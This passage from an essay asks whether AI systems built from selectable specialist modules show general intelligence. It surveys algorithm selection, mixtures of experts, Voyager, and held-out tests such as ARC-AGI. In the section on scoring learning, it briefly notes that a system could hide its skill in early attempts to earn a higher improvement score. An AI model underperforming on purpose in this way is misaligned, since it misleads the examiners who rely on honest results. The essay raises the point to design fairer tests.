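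*SEAgent* (2025), which bears more directly on the switch, describes an agent that teaches itself to use computer programs by trial and error. Training one agent on several programs at once gave worse results than training a specialist for each, which suggests that learning one program interfered with learning others. The researchers then taught a single model from the specialists' successful attempts and let it practise on all the programs. This model did better than the specialists' combined results, which are what a switch that always chose the right specialist would have achieved. Some of the gain may come from the additional practice, but the result counts against the idea that a collection of specialists always sets the upper limit on performance.

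### Chollet's argument that developers can buy skill

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that learning, by itself, does little to answer the objection. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argues that developers can produce skill at any known task by building in enough of their own knowledge, as chess programmers do, or by supplying enough training data.

His example of the second way is a program that stores a huge number of video game situations with the right action for each. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. The program technically learns, and if its developers can generate unlimited data, they can store enough situations for it to play very well. But it never gets better at handling situations unlike those it has stored. It is close to Block's lookup table, except that its entries are filled in by training.

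Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game *Dota 2* after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet concludes that we should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, instead of how much skill it ends up with. In simplified notation, his measure is

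I = the average over tasks of w · θ · G / (P + E).

Here w is the value we place on doing the task, and θ is the level of skill the system must reach. The other quantities depend on the shortest computer program that would do the task well enough.

- P, for priors, is the share of that program's information that the system already contains before training.
- E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale. Repetition that teaches it nothing more does not count, but a slow learner that needs the same information many times builds up a larger E.
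- G, for generalisation difficulty, is the share of the program that would still be missing if we had both the untrained system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. If behaviour that was good enough in training is also good enough in the test, G is zero.

The full formula also averages over the possible courses of training, so a system that reaches the required skill only half the time gets less credit.

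Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task, with w and θ equal to 1, G equal to 0.6 and P equal to 0.2. One needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. The other needs experience of 1.0, so it scores 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. They would tie on an ordinary test of skill, but the faster learner is three times as intelligent by this measure.

A fixed switch scores zero. It already contains an adequate program for every task on its list, so P is 1 and, with nothing missing, G is zero. Adding ten thousand more modules would not change the score. The measure therefore distinguishes having many skills from being able to acquire new ones.

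The measure is less useful for assessing isolated learners. In its basic version, a system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge and keeps nothing from earlier tasks. It therefore could not distinguish the made-up learner in the transfer table from three isolated ones if they all learned equally fast from scratch. Chollet notes that others could extend the measure to learning over a lifetime.

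Nobody can calculate the score exactly for a realistic system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The score also depends on which tasks we include and how we value them, and Chollet thinks human tasks are the sensible choice. He offers the formula as a useful guide, not as the only correct definition of intelligence. He recommends using held-out tasks to compare systems that begin with similar knowledge, and he designed a set of puzzles called ARC for this purpose.

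The measure does not reflect how useful a system is, so it would not help a hospital choose one to read X-rays. Chollet agrees that a test of skill is the right test when the goal is skill at a known task.

### What a new task still requires of people

Critics of learning switches can argue that training is another way for developers to fill in a case. The developers choose the task, supply a score or some demonstrations, pay for the computers and stop when the results are good enough. The chess case still contains a chess program.

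Training strengthens the objection in one respect, because it makes large switches easier to build. If each of the 1,140 three-skill combinations in the earlier example needed its own network and as much practice as one Atari game, they would take about 119 years of play in total. Computers can run that practice in parallel and faster than real time, whereas programmers would have to analyse each combination themselves. The premise that somebody could supply a program for every task on a list is therefore more plausible than it was when people wrote all the programs by hand.

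On the other side, a learner that needs no new design for a new task can gain abilities that a fixed switch can't. If both are given the new card game and can play it repeatedly and see the score, the fixed switch will fail until someone writes a module for it, while a fresh copy of the learner may play well after enough practice. By the definition of general intelligence used here, this is a real but limited form of generality. It extends only to tasks that the learner can represent and practise, and some tasks, such as comforting a grieving friend, have no score to practise against.

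The amount of work people must do for each new task is a good indication of how general a program is. For the Atari program, they only had to connect the game and let the program train, while for AlphaZero they had to write out the rules and a way to represent the board and the moves. Gato's new stacking task required them to guide a robot arm through 500 demonstrations. Each of these took less work than writing a chess program, and only the demonstrations required people who could do the task well.

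Programs called solvers can also reduce this work. A solver takes a description of a problem in a standard form and works out the answer without any training. A planning program, for example, can accept any starting point, goal and list of possible actions. Its code never changes, yet it can solve problems its programmers never imagined. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, contrasts solvers with learners, which he thinks can handle a new problem only after experience with related ones. A fixed switch containing a good solver could therefore be more flexible than a switch full of frozen networks. But somebody still has to describe each problem in the form the solver accepts, which can be the hardest part.

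What a pass shows also depends on what the examiner counts as part of the system. If the candidate is a set of 49 finished networks, a pass shows that it can play 49 games. The examiner can test whether it learns a fiftieth if the candidate also includes the learning program and the computers to run it. In the Atari experiment, people decided that each game was a new task and started a new network for it. To do this without people, a system would need a dispatcher that could detect when none of its existing modules was suitable.

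## What changes when the dispatcher learns

A dispatcher can learn which module to use from records of how well each one did on earlier problems. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set out the general form of this task. Given a problem x, several algorithms that might solve it, and a way to measure how well each one does, the selector computes features f(x), which are properties of the problem that take less computation to find than its solution. It then picks an algorithm S(f(x)). The aim is to find the rule S that gives the best performance over the problems likely to come up. The algorithms can stay unchanged because only S is learned.

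### Choosing among fixed programs

The best-known success involves satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of determining whether a logical formula can be made true by some combination of true and false values for its variables. Many problems in scheduling, planning and circuit design can take this form. No solver is best for every formula, since a program that is quick on one may be much slower than its rivals on another.

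Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) built SATzilla, a dispatcher for a collection of these solvers. They ran every solver on a large set of formulas and, for each solver, fitted an equation that predicts its running time from features of the formula, such as the number of variables. Given a new formula, SATzilla computes these features and runs the solver with the shortest predicted time.

1. It runs one or two solvers for a few seconds, in case the formula is easy.
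2. It computes the features. If this takes too long, it runs a backup solver that the builders chose in advance.
3. It predicts how long each solver would take and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.
4. If that solver crashes, it runs the next best.

On a mixed set of formulas, SATzilla averaged 159 seconds of processor time, compared with 389 for the best single solver, and solved 20% more formulas within the 20-minute limit. It also won three gold medals at the 2007 SAT competition. People still supplied some of the skill, because choosing useful features took expert knowledge of SAT.

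A later version of SATzilla compares the solvers in pairs. For each pair, a learned classifier votes for one of the two, and SATzilla runs the solver with the most votes. In training, a bad choice counts for more when it wastes more time. Xu, Hutter and colleagues tested this version in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, using formulas from the 2011 competition that they had left out of its training. The table shows the percentage solved within 5,000 seconds.

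| Type of formula | Best single solver | SATzilla | Perfect choice among the same solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From practical applications | 71.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Crafted by hand | 49.7% | 66.0% | 73.7% |
| Randomly generated | 60.3% | 80.8% | 82.0% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary dispatcher that always picks the best solver for each formula. SATzilla achieved about 94% of the possible gain on random formulas but only 29% on those from practical applications, so how much a dispatcher can learn depends heavily on the problems. Even the imaginary dispatcher would leave between 16% and 26% of the formulas unsolved. Xu and colleagues also found that the solvers that helped SATzilla most used unusual methods and could solve formulas on which all the others failed, though they were often not the best solvers overall.

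Learned selection faced a harder test in video games. The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, tested entries on games that the entrants had not seen, to prevent them from writing a program for each game. A program did not get the rules, but it could simulate the effects of its moves and had 40 milliseconds to choose each one.

Programs that switch between methods still won five of the eight single-player contests up to 2018, according to the list of winners in *General Video Game AI* (Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues, 2018). YOLOBOT won four of them with a very simple dispatcher, which checks whether chance affects the game. If chance plays no part, YOLOBOT looks for a winning sequence of moves that it can replay exactly. Otherwise, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by simulating many ways the game might continue.

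YOLOBOT's makers wrote that rule themselves, but a dispatcher can also learn one. *Algorithms that select which algorithm should play which game* (Togelius, 2016) describes a dispatcher that uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the game, to choose among some of the best entries from 2014 and 2015. On games outside its training set, it beat every program in its collection. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) reports that this kind of selector, with seven programs to choose from, outperformed the winners of both years. In later work, Togelius and his colleagues found that two questions, whether the player's character can shoot and whether it can die, were enough to divide the games into four classes that suited different algorithms.

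The records that such a dispatcher learns from take a lot of work to collect. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) points out that many of these games involve chance, so researchers may need dozens of trials for each of thousands of game-program pairs.

These results are a problem for a simple version of the objection, because a switch did well on games its builders had never seen. It could do so because its modules were search methods for broad classes of game, and each could attempt any game in the competition. But Perez-Liebana and Gaina, in *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning*, put YOLOBOT's win rate between 41.6% and 63.8%, depending on the set of games, and Togelius notes that no existing algorithm plays many of the games well.

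A higher average can also hide a lack of progress on the hard cases. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, warns that a system can beat its rivals on average by specialising in some of the tasks, without doing better on the rest. Adding one more specialist to a portfolio raises its average in this way.

### The limits of choosing

SATzilla learned from a large set of past results. A dispatcher can also start with no information about its modules and learn while it works. The Hedge algorithm, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, does this with a guarantee on its performance.

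1. Every module starts with a weight of 1.
2. In each round, the dispatcher picks a module at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the round, the dispatcher learns the loss of every module, from 0 for a perfect result to 1 for complete failure. It multiplies each module's weight by e^(−η × loss), so modules that did badly become less likely choices.

The number η sets how fast the weights change. With N modules, T rounds and η = √(8 ln N / T), Hedge's expected total loss satisfies

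loss of Hedge ≤ loss of the best single module + √((T/2) ln N).

For 100 modules and 10,000 rounds, the last term is about 152, or 0.015 a round. If the best module loses 0.2 a round on average, Hedge loses at most about 0.215, without any advance information about which module is best. With 10,000 modules over the same number of rounds, the term rises only to about 215. The guarantee is much weaker in a short trial. Over 100 rounds with 100 modules, the term is about 15, or 0.15 a round.

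The guarantee assumes the dispatcher finds out how every module would have done, which may mean running all of them. It also compares Hedge only with the best single module. Suppose chess and bridge alternate, and each of two modules plays one game perfectly and fails at the other. The best single module then fails half the time, so the guarantee allows Hedge to fail about half the time too. A dispatcher that first identified the game and then chose the matching module would never fail. It could learn which module to choose by keeping a separate set of weights for each kind of task it can recognise.

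No such improvement can get past the modules themselves. A hard selector passes on the output of one module unchanged, so for any task x,

loss of the selector on x ≥ the smallest loss of any module on x.

If the chess, bridge and translation programs all score 0 on the newly invented card game, the dispatcher scores 0 however it chooses among them. Learning can help it make fewer mistakes in choosing, but it can't enable the switch to handle a task that none of its programs can do. Hedge's guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best program still holds, but it doesn't help here because even the best program fails in every round.

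The limit applies to each choice separately, so a dispatcher can get around it on a long task by choosing more than once. Suppose a game begins with a puzzle and ends with a chase, and one module can solve only the puzzle while another can survive only the chase. Each would lose the game alone, but a dispatcher that switched modules after the puzzle could win. Togelius suggests switching algorithms during play for a similar reason.

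### Mixtures of experts

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described a system, now known as a mixture of experts, in which the dispatcher and the modules learn together. The modules, called experts, are neural networks. Another network, the gate, looks at the input and gives each expert a weight. In the usual notation, the output is

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x),

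where E_i(x) is the output of expert i and g_i is its weight. When one expert does better than the others on some input, training raises its weight for similar inputs, so it also learns more from them. The builders decide how many experts there are, but they don't have to decide what each one is for.

A weighted sum can produce an answer that none of the experts gave. If one expert outputs 2, another outputs 6 and the gate weights them equally, the result is 4. When 4 is the right answer, the mixture is correct although both experts are wrong, so the limit on hard selectors does not apply. The gain from a single sum is modest, however, because if the weights are positive and add up to one, the result must lie between the experts' answers.

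Stacking the sums in layers removes that restriction, because each layer can transform the previous layer's output. Many large language models work this way. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, explain that in each layer a router (the gate) scores the experts for every token (a word or part of a word), selects the few with the highest scores, combines their outputs, and passes the result to the next layer. Developers use this design mainly to save computation, since most of the network is idle for each token.

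*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in all. Each token uses two of the eight experts in each layer. There are 28 ways to choose two experts from eight, so a token can take 28^32 paths through the network, or about 2 × 10^46, which is far more than the number of programs anyone could write or the number of tasks on any list.

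There are too many paths for each to be a program that somebody wrote for a task. Their number is not evidence of ability, because an untrained network of the same design has just as many, and a trained one may use only a tiny fraction of them. More importantly, all the paths run through the same 256 experts. An expert that becomes useful for one task is then available for others, whereas the chess program in a fixed switch never helps with translation.

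### What the experts specialise in

A mixture of experts would still resemble the switch in the objection if it had one expert for chess, another for law and a third for medicine. Some researchers have found experts that specialised in broad subjects like these, while others have found that experts responded mostly to particular words or to grammar.

Herbst and colleagues think both descriptions are incomplete. For each of hundreds of experts, they collected the passages of text on which the expert had the most effect, had a language model write a short description of what the expert seemed to do, and had another model test the description on new passages. The typical expert had a small, specific job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. An expert like this works only on LaTeX, but it cannot write a formula by itself.

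The researchers measured an expert's effect on the model's output because a router may select an expert that contributes almost nothing. A weakness of this method is that the passages where an expert has the strongest effect may not show the smaller things it does elsewhere.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how much weight routers gave to each expert for Hebrew and for English. In Nemotron, 18 of the 128 experts received more weight for Hebrew, 16 received more for English, and 94 showed no clear difference. In another model, 56% of the experts received more weight for one of the languages. These figures use weights averaged across all layers for each expert number. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks, so the averaging may have hidden some specialists.

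Specialisation therefore exists, but its extent varies between models, and most of the specialists do much less than a program for a whole task would. The model has to combine many of them to translate a letter or solve an equation, and the router makes a new selection for every token in every layer. Fodor argued that some part of any modular mind must accept every kind of input. The router must do this too, but it does so by scoring tokens and never has to identify the task as a whole.

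A router inside a language model is therefore not a big switch, but it does not make the model general either. Developers usually stop training both the router and the experts before release. When a new task arrives, the model can recombine its existing experts, which may be enough, but it cannot add new ones.

### Noticing that no module fits

A dispatcher that could add modules would first have to recognise when it needed one. *Improved algorithm selection in the hyper-agent approach to General Video Game Playing* (Quintana Pelayo, Clappers and colleagues, 2020), a student project at Maastricht University, describes a method that looks suitable. The system sorts games into categories by features such as whether the game is a puzzle. If a game is not similar enough to any existing category, the system starts a new one. A setting called vigilance controls how similar a game must be to join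 an existing category. With the value the team chose, the system sorted 81 games into six categories.

The system then assigned each category whichever of ten existing programs had done best on its games, so a new category added no new skill. One category contained only two games, and four programs tied for first place. The students also found that all ten programs did poorly on a large group of games scattered across every category. A game can look familiar even when no module plays it well, so unusual features are an unreliable sign that the system needs a new module.

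Watching how the current module is doing may work better. Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe a way to predict whether a program will win, using measurements taken during play, including its score, how quickly it settles on each move, and whether its simulations are finding more and more ways to lose. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that these predictions were highly reliable on games outside the training set. A dispatcher could use them to drop a failing module early. If every module seemed likely to fail, the dispatcher would have good reason to make another. But the method needs a score and a way to simulate the future, which many tasks outside games do not provide.

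### Making the module

Some systems already create a module for each task, with mixed results. One group that Perez-Liebana and colleagues discuss used artificial evolution to produce a separate formula for guiding the search in each of five games, but none did better than the standard formula. The self-composing system of Malagón and colleagues does better because its new modules can draw on the old ones, but somebody has to tell it when a new task begins.

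A language model that writes programs can create a much wider range of modules. An early example is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the language model GPT-4 to write programs that play *Minecraft*, a video game in which players gather materials and make things from them.

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the current situation, such as making a better pickaxe.
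2. It writes a short program for the task, using any helpful programs from the system's library.
3. The system runs the program in the game and returns any error messages, and GPT-4 revises the code.
4. GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into the library with a description, so that the system can find it again.

The library is a switch that gains programs over time, and its programs can call one another. For example, a program for making a pickaxe can use an earlier one for collecting wood. The guarantee for Hedge suggests that adding programs need not make selection much harder, at least when the dispatcher can see how all the programs would have done.

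Wang and colleagues tested which parts of Voyager mattered by removing or replacing them. Voyager obtained 5.7 times as many kinds of item when GPT-4 wrote its code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did. Removing the check on whether a task was complete cut the number by 73%. Without the library of stored programs, the system made progress at first and then levelled off. The library was useful, but the system also depended heavily on being able to write new programs and tell whether they worked.

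*Minecraft* is an easy case in some respects. GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about the game, and the game shows clearly whether a player has a pickaxe. The creating step has to do more when a task is really new. It must work out what would count as success when nobody supplies a score, find the information it needs, and produce something that works. It must also detect its own failures and store the result so that the dispatcher can find it for the right tasks later.

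The step that creates new modules can also be narrow. A program that makes quiz modules by putting new questions into a template could produce ten thousand of them and never produce one that plays chess. Coverage should therefore be measured as the share of new tasks for which the program can make a working module. The number of modules in the library would be a very misleading measure.

If the creating step can make good modules for a wide range of tasks that nobody prepared it for, the whole system is generally intelligent by the definition used here, even though it has a dispatcher and a collection of special-purpose programs. Most of its generality comes from the creating step. The library saves the system from solving the same problem twice. With the library alone, the system would be a fixed switch with modules for the tasks that had already come up.

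## Tests on tasks the builders have not seen

On familiar tasks, a system that can write a new program when it needs one may do no better than a system that already has the program stored. To tell them apart, an examiner has to set tasks the builders have not seen. Such a test could be designed so that a fixed switch, which can only choose among its stored programs, would fail it.

1. Define the class of tasks in writing, for example "card games for two players that an adult can learn in ten minutes". The builders may read the definition.
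2. Wait until the builders have finished the system, then produce new tasks from the class, either with a program that generates them or by paying people to invent them.
3. Keep the tasks from the builders, and don't let them change the system until the test is over.
4. Give the system the instructions a person would get and a stated amount of practice, such as ten hours.
5. Score it at several points during the practice as well as at the end.
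6. Give people the same tasks, instructions and practice, for comparison.

These made-up scores on one new card game show why the examiner needs more than the final result.

| System | Before practice | After 1 hour | After 5 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed switch without a module for the game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow learner | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Fast learner | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
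| Fixed switch that happens to have a module | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last three systems tie after ten hours, but the switch that has a module for the game does best at every earlier point, so a careless examiner might mistake it for the fastest learner. If people need practice at the game and a system does not, the game was probably not new to the system.

Scoring only the improvement would avoid this mistake, but Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* that it would give the best score to the system that best hid its skill in the early attempts. They propose giving the system a fixed amount of time for each task. The system decides when to switch from learning to evaluation, cannot switch back, and is scored only on the evaluation, so it gains nothing by playing badly at first. The examiner should still record the scores during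 learning, because the final score alone doesn't show whether the system learned the task or already knew it.

### How many tasks to set

Suppose a switch covers 95% of the class and never fails a task it covers. It passes one randomly chosen task with probability 0.95, and n of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. Its chance of a perfect score on 20 tasks is therefore 0.36. The examiner needs 59 tasks to bring that chance below 0.05.

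| Coverage | Chance of passing 20 tasks | Tasks needed to bring the chance below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 14 |
| 95% | 0.36 | 59 |
| 99% | 0.82 | 299 |

A short hidden test is therefore enough to expose a switch with large gaps, but not one whose builders have been thorough.

The calculation assumes that the examiner draws each task independently from the whole class, so that passing one task doesn't make the switch any more likely to have a module for the next. Tasks that come in families break this assumption. If 60 tasks consist of 12 families of five, and a module that handles one member of a family handles all five, the examiner has effectively made only 12 draws, and the switch passes all 60 tasks with probability 0.95¹², or 0.54. Taking one task from each family would fix this.

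Requiring a perfect score can also fail systems that are not switches. A general system that succeeds on 97% of tasks would complete 59 in a row only 17% of the time. A better test would allow some failures, include more tasks, and check whether the system improves with practice on the ones it fails, which a fixed switch cannot do.

The result applies only to the class of tasks the examiner drew from, however many tasks the examiner sets. A switch that covers every two-player card game would pass 59 or 59,000 tasks from that class even if it could do nothing else.

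### When the builders know how the questions are made

Hiding the individual questions helps little if the builders know how they are generated. For example, Šprogar (2025), in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*, lists twelve properties that he thinks any generally intelligent system must have, and provides a public test for each in a collection called AGITB. The system receives a stream of patterns, each made of ten on-off signals, and must predict the next pattern. A typical sequence has seven patterns, which allows 2^70 possible sequences. Ruling out those where a signal is on twice in a row leaves about 2^51, which is still too many for anyone to store an answer to each.

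The standard for passing is strict. Most of the tests use random patterns, and a system must succeed in all 5,000 trials of each. By the same reasoning as for the switch, a system that failed more than about 0.06% of such trials would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 5,000.

Šprogar nevertheless built a learner that passed all twelve tests and is, by his own account, "not intelligent in any meaningful sense". He combined a small neural network, statistics about which signals tend to follow which, a switch that falls back on the statistics when the network's prediction is wrong, and a built-in preference for explaining a change as a shift of the whole pattern. No part of the learner refers to a test, but the built-in preference more or less supplies the shifting rule that one test requires the system to discover. He had also adjusted the learner's settings whenever it failed during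 development.

He therefore holds that a pass is informative only if the designers did not know the tests, and nobody has yet reported such a pass. He published the tests in 2025, so fewer and fewer designers will be able to say they did not know them. He accepts this drawback because he wants researchers to use the tests as a development tool, and a failure is informative whether or not the designers have read the tests.

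### Games from a public generator

In Metagame, the contest Pell proposed in 1992, everyone can see the procedure that generates the games. Each program receives the rules of newly generated games and plays many matches of each against the other entrants. Its programmers can't help it once the contest has begun. Pell suggested giving programs 24 hours to analyse a new game, 20 minutes to play each match and three minutes between matches to learn from the last one.

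Pell also wrote a game generator, which *METAGAME in symmetric chess-like games* describes. It randomly picks the board size, the complexity of the pieces and how they move, within a class of games broad enough to include most aspects of chess, shogi and draughts. One game it produced is called Turncoat-Chess.

Pell considered having people invent the games instead. He decided against it, at least for the short term, because programmers would have to guess what the inventors might think of, which would make the results harder to interpret scientifically. That is a fair concern for someone comparing research methods, but the inventors' unpredictability helps an examiner who is worried about switches.

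Builders could use a public generator to produce a million games, train a network on them, and enter a contest where the next game is new but very much like the others. The network would have learned something broader than chess, since it could play games that nobody had seen. But it would have learned only one family of board games, and a high score would not be evidence about anything else. Pell noticed the simpler problem that a naive but fast program might beat more sophisticated ones because the class of games is restricted.

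In 2005, researchers at Stanford University started General Game Playing, an annual competition that used a wider class of games. Programs received the rules of a game in a logical language and had to play without human help. The language could originally describe any finite game without chance or hidden information, including puzzles and games for several players. Builders therefore could not write a separate module for each possible game.

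Entrants found one method that covered much of the class. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 using Monte Carlo tree search, the technique that YOLOBOT later used in video games. The program needs no advance knowledge of the game but, like a planning program, it needs somebody to write out the rules in a form it can use. The same method wouldn't help a program that had to work out the rules itself or take over a colleague's unfinished report.

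### Every environment a computer could produce

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to avoid choosing a class at all. Their measure of universal intelligence, from 2007, includes every environment that a computer program could generate, where an environment is a task together with its rules for giving rewards. As Schaul and colleagues present it, the measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V_μ(π), summed over all environments μ.

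Here π is the system, V_μ(π) is its expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The sum is much like the ordinary average for a task list, except that the list is infinite and the weights depend on simplicity. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many equal positive weights would have an infinite total.

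Nobody can calculate the measure, because to know K(μ) an examiner would have to be sure that no shorter program describes the same environment. The examiner could never rule out all the shorter programs, since some run for a very long time without finishing, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. The measure also ignores how much computing a system needs, so a system that took a billion years over each move would score the same as one that made the same moves instantly.

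Even this measure does not logically exclude a switch. The weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of environments must account for 99% of it. A switch would score almost as well as any system could if it had an excellent module for each of those environments and a dispatcher that could quickly identify the current one. The set is probably far too large for anyone to build such a switch, which would make it, like Block's table of conversations, possible only in principle.

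Schaul and colleagues turned the measure into something an examiner could use. They replace K(μ) with

l(μ) + log τ(μ),

where l(μ) is the length of whatever description of the environment is available, even if a shorter one exists, and τ(μ) is the time it takes to run. They limit the environments to games, draw games at random with simpler ones more likely to come up, and average the results. The estimate gets more accurate as the examiner draws more games.

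However, builders could exploit the preference for simple games. The simplest games in a given language would come up repeatedly, and builders could find them by working through the shortest descriptions. An examiner could discard any game that has already appeared, but the test would then depart from Legg and Hutter's weights.

### Puzzles that stay hidden

The best-known tests with held-out tasks are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of Chollet's work on measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to let objects fall as if by gravity, or to delete everything except the largest shape. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of the puzzles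 hidden.

In ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, the unfamiliar environments are small video games. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.

Here *a* is the number of actions the system used, and *h* is the number used by the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A system scores 0.25 if it uses twice as many actions as that person, and 0.01 if it uses ten times as many. Systems that learn from less experience therefore score higher. The formula counts only actions in the game, so the time a system spends thinking between moves does not affect its score.

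When the test came out, people could solve all 135 games and the best AI model scored 0.37%. The results in late 2026 are very different. The December scores in this table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% for the average person | 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 in July; 91.25% for the competition winner in December |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Solved every game | 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2; 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra |
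| ARC-AGI-3, harness that preserves reasoning | Solved every game | 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra |

Claude Opus 5 also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, a score of 100% means matching a very good human player on every level, so the average person would score below that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

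These systems solved puzzles they had not seen, which a fixed switch with a module for each known puzzle could not do. It is less clear how far the ability extends beyond puzzles of this type. Once a format is public, builders can make similar puzzles and train on them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that the previous year's winning entry, which scored 24.03% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, relied heavily on artificially generated data.

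Some systems that do well on the grid puzzles can do nothing else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, small by current standards, that learned only from ARC puzzles. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any neural network, achieved by searching for short programs using hand-built pattern detectors. A specialist can therefore solve a large part of ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for specialists, though Faisal mentions another small network, with 76 million parameters, that reached 35.69% in 2026.

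Some evidence also suggests that a large general model benefited from practice on similar puzzles. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the previous record. ARC Prize attributed this to better logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a much smaller gain on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, much as the switch in the card-game example performed well without any practice. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than an older model, Opus 4.8. Two games are too few to show whether better reasoning or practice on similar puzzles explains the ARC-AGI-3 score, and both may have contributed.

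Builders can also prepare for a test through the harness. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a harness that people had made by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. We would expect this pattern from a fixed switch, and only the unfamiliar game revealed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet's rule forbids a harness from containing knowledge of the test's format but allows general settings open to every customer. This rule seems right, since a setting that preserves a model's reasoning between moves is useful in any game.

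The foundation does not present the puzzles as a complete test of general intelligence. Its president, Greg Kamradt, says in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that ARC-AGI-1 measures the ability to learn "within a narrow domain". He means that learning new grid puzzles quickly does not show that someone can learn English.

### People who invent the tasks

A human judge can draw on a much wider class of tasks than a puzzle generator. In Ng's Turing-AGI Test, the judge designs a job lasting several days and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The candidate, a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

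Ng wants the tasks kept secret mainly because AI teams adjust their models to published tests, at least indirectly. The training period is just as useful for exposing a switch, because the judge can teach a procedure that contradicts normal practice. For example, the call centre might refund customers before asking what went wrong. A module that had learned the usual procedure would still ask first.

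But a single job is a very small sample. A switch that covers 95% of remote jobs would pass 95% of the time, and builders can guess that judges will think of call centres, bookkeeping and arranging meetings. Setting 59 three-day jobs would take 177 days of work by skilled people as well as by the machine. Judges could save some of that effort by inventing odd jobs, such as sorting complaints by rules they made up that morning.

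Ethan Mollick tried something similar on a small scale, without a human candidate for comparison. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in One Useful Thing, he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six games. Probably no one had prepared a module for that task, although developers do train these models to write code.

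Examiners can also search deliberately for failures instead of sampling tasks at random. Kamradt defines AGI along these lines, as the point when we can no longer come up with problems that people can solve and AI cannot. If a switch covers 95% of tasks, an examiner who picks tasks at random needs 20 on average to find one it can't do. An examiner who has watched it work and looks for strange combinations of skills may need only two or three.

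The result of such a search is harder to express as a number. The 0.05 calculation no longer applies, because finding no failures might mean either that there are few or that nobody looked very hard. A failure doesn't prove that the system is a switch, since people have blind spots too, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion. The searchers should collect many failures and see whether the system can learn to overcome them. They must also stop the builders from repairing the system during the search, or the builders will add a module to the switch for each reported failure.

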